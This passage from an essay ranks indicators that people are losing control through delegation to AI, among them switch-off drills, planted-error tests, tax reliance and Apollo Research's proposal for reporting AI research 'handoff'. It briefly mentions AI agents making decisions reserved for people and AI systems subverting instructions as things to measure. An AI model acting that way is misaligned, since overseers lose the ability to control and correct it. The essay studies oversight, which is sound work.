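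The analysis covers one company's consumer product. It measures only the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users did afterwards. Part of the increase could come from changes in who uses Claude and for what. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This may be the most useful result for choosing indicators, because it means satisfaction surveys could improve while people were losing control.

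### The time and cost of switching off

An institution can compare how long it would take to restore work by hand with how long people could manage without it. Suppose a benefits office hands its decisions to AI, and applicants can wait at most 30 days for their money. With invented figures, the office might find the following in its drills:

| Year | Applications that AI decides | Days to restore decisions by hand |
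|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5 |
| 3 | 90% | 12 |
| 5 | 95% | 28 |
| 7 | 96% | 60 |

Between years 5 and 7, the share of applications that AI decides rises by only one percentage point, but the office loses its ability to go back to human decisions without leaving applicants unpaid. An official who watched only that share would have been most worried in the first three years, when going back was still easy.

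A drill is much better evidence than an estimate, but it can still mislead. An office might restore its work in 12 days with help from officials in a neighboring office, but if the same AI system failed everywhere, every office would need help at once.

The US government reversed an AI deployment, in a sense, on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare treated the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

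The episode clearly showed that a government had the legal power to make a leading company withdraw its best products, even when many people thought competition made any restraint impossible. It was a much weaker test of whether society could manage without AI. For 19 days customers could use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor, and an organization that wanted neither could postpone some of its work. The withdrawal meant replacing newer AI systems with slightly less capable ones, whereas reversing a handover would mean replacing AI systems with people.

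The episode would be more informative if we had figures on what customers did during those 19 days. If many went back to doing the work by hand and managed well, that would be good evidence that delegation was still reversible. If hardly any tried, we would know only that they had an easier option. The return of the models is also ambiguous, since a government might lift such an order because its concerns have been met or because keeping it in force has become too expensive.

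Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using it internally, where it may be helping to build the next one. Bills before Congress would give the government broader powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security act in an emergency, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for the secretary of commerce. The bills would settle who may order a shutdown, but officials would still need drills to find out how long hospitals and banks could cope with one.

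### Whether states still need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because states depend on them. If so, a decline in that dependence could be a sign that people are losing political influence, even before elections or laws change. One indicator would be the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, although income tax also covers investment income.

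National statistics are harder to manipulate than a company's reports about itself, because tax offices, employers and outside economists can compare their figures. But they come out late, and a change in them can have many causes. A government could shift from payroll taxes to sales taxes without needing its citizens any less. A state can also get much of its income from sources other than its citizens' work and still listen to them. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, though it was one long before it found the oil.

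A more direct measure would be how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force against its own citizens. If putting down a protest takes 10,000 soldiers and police officers, a few hundred refusals could make a difference, but if it takes 50 operators of automated systems, the government could choose them for their loyalty. Armed forces keep much of this information secret, so a legislature might have to collect it in closed hearings.

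### Apollo's proposal to make delegation visible

Governments know little about how far AI companies have automated their own research. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call this automation "handoff" and consider it complete when no human remains in the loop. They divide it into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. In their view, companies have handed over most of the work and are quickly handing over the review. People still set the general direction and make decisions such as whether to release a model, but some companies expect AI to be developing its own successors by 2027 or 2028.

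Companies choose what to publish and when, and each uses its own measures. Their reports on new models describe a product at its release but don't cover how the company organizes its research. Apollo wants a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a common standard quickly. Companies would then report confidentially to the government, publicly, or both, and independent assessors would check the reports.

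Besides the tests with planted errors, companies would report how much computing power AI agents can use for experiments without asking anyone. Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people and describe every case in which an AI agent made one of them anyway. A shrinking list would be an especially clear signal, because a company would have to remove a decision from it.

Confidential reporting would also answer part of Anthropic's objection to publishing METR's evidence, since competitors wouldn't see that evidence. But the proposal covers only AI companies. The reports could show that humans were losing control of AI research, but not that a ministry could no longer write a budget. Apollo tests AI monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might benefit from a rule that required more testing. This is a reason to let others help design the standard, though the gap in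 public information is real.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer list of 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert instructions. It focuses on the "oversight gap," the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can check. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. More delegation can therefore come with better oversight, which is another reason not to treat the amount of delegation as a warning by itself.

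Chan and colleagues think that no single measure is good enough and that several should be read together. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that in any year an institution has a 5 percent chance of being about to pass its point of no return. An indicator gives the alarm in 80 percent of the years when this danger is real and in 20 percent of the others. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is only about 17 percent (0.04 / 0.23). If two such indicators give the alarm in the same year and their errors are independent, that chance rises to about 46 percent.

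Two figures from the same company wouldn't be independent in this sense, particularly if the same AI model had produced both. A hospital drill and a national tax statistic are much closer to being independent.

### Which indicators would warn first, and which best

Nobody has followed any of these indicators through an actual loss of control, so any ranking is a matter of judgment. Taking earliness and reliability together, a reasonable order would be:

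| Indicator | How early | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Performance without AI, with newcomers counted separately | Often years ahead | High, if the tests stay the same |
| 2. Time and cost to switch off | Months to years ahead | High in a drill, low as an estimate |
| 3. Planted errors that people catch and correct | Months to years ahead | Medium, because people may suspect a test |
| 4. States' reliance on human labor and taxes | Late for one institution, perhaps early for politics | Medium, because many other things affect it |
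| 5. Share of work that AI leads | Earliest of all | Low, because the work may be easy to take back |
| 6. Slower recovery in existing records | Early in theory | Low, because records are short |

The share of work that AI leads ranks near the bottom of these indicators, even though it changes first, because it would have flagged most of the delegations that people have never regretted. It is still the best guide to where to run the expensive tests, since there is little point in running a drill in an office that has delegated nothing.

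The order could depend on the group. For an AI company whose systems are close to building their successors, planted errors may matter more than unaided performance, because people could stop the research without being able to do it themselves. A hospital can't stop treating patients, so its doctors' unaided performance comes first.

The best indicators also need a baseline. A ministry that runs its first drill ten years after delegating its work to AI will learn how well its officials perform now, but not how much skill they have lost, and by then it may not dare to switch the system off. It could establish a baseline by timing and scoring the work before the AI contract begins, while the people who do it every day are still there.
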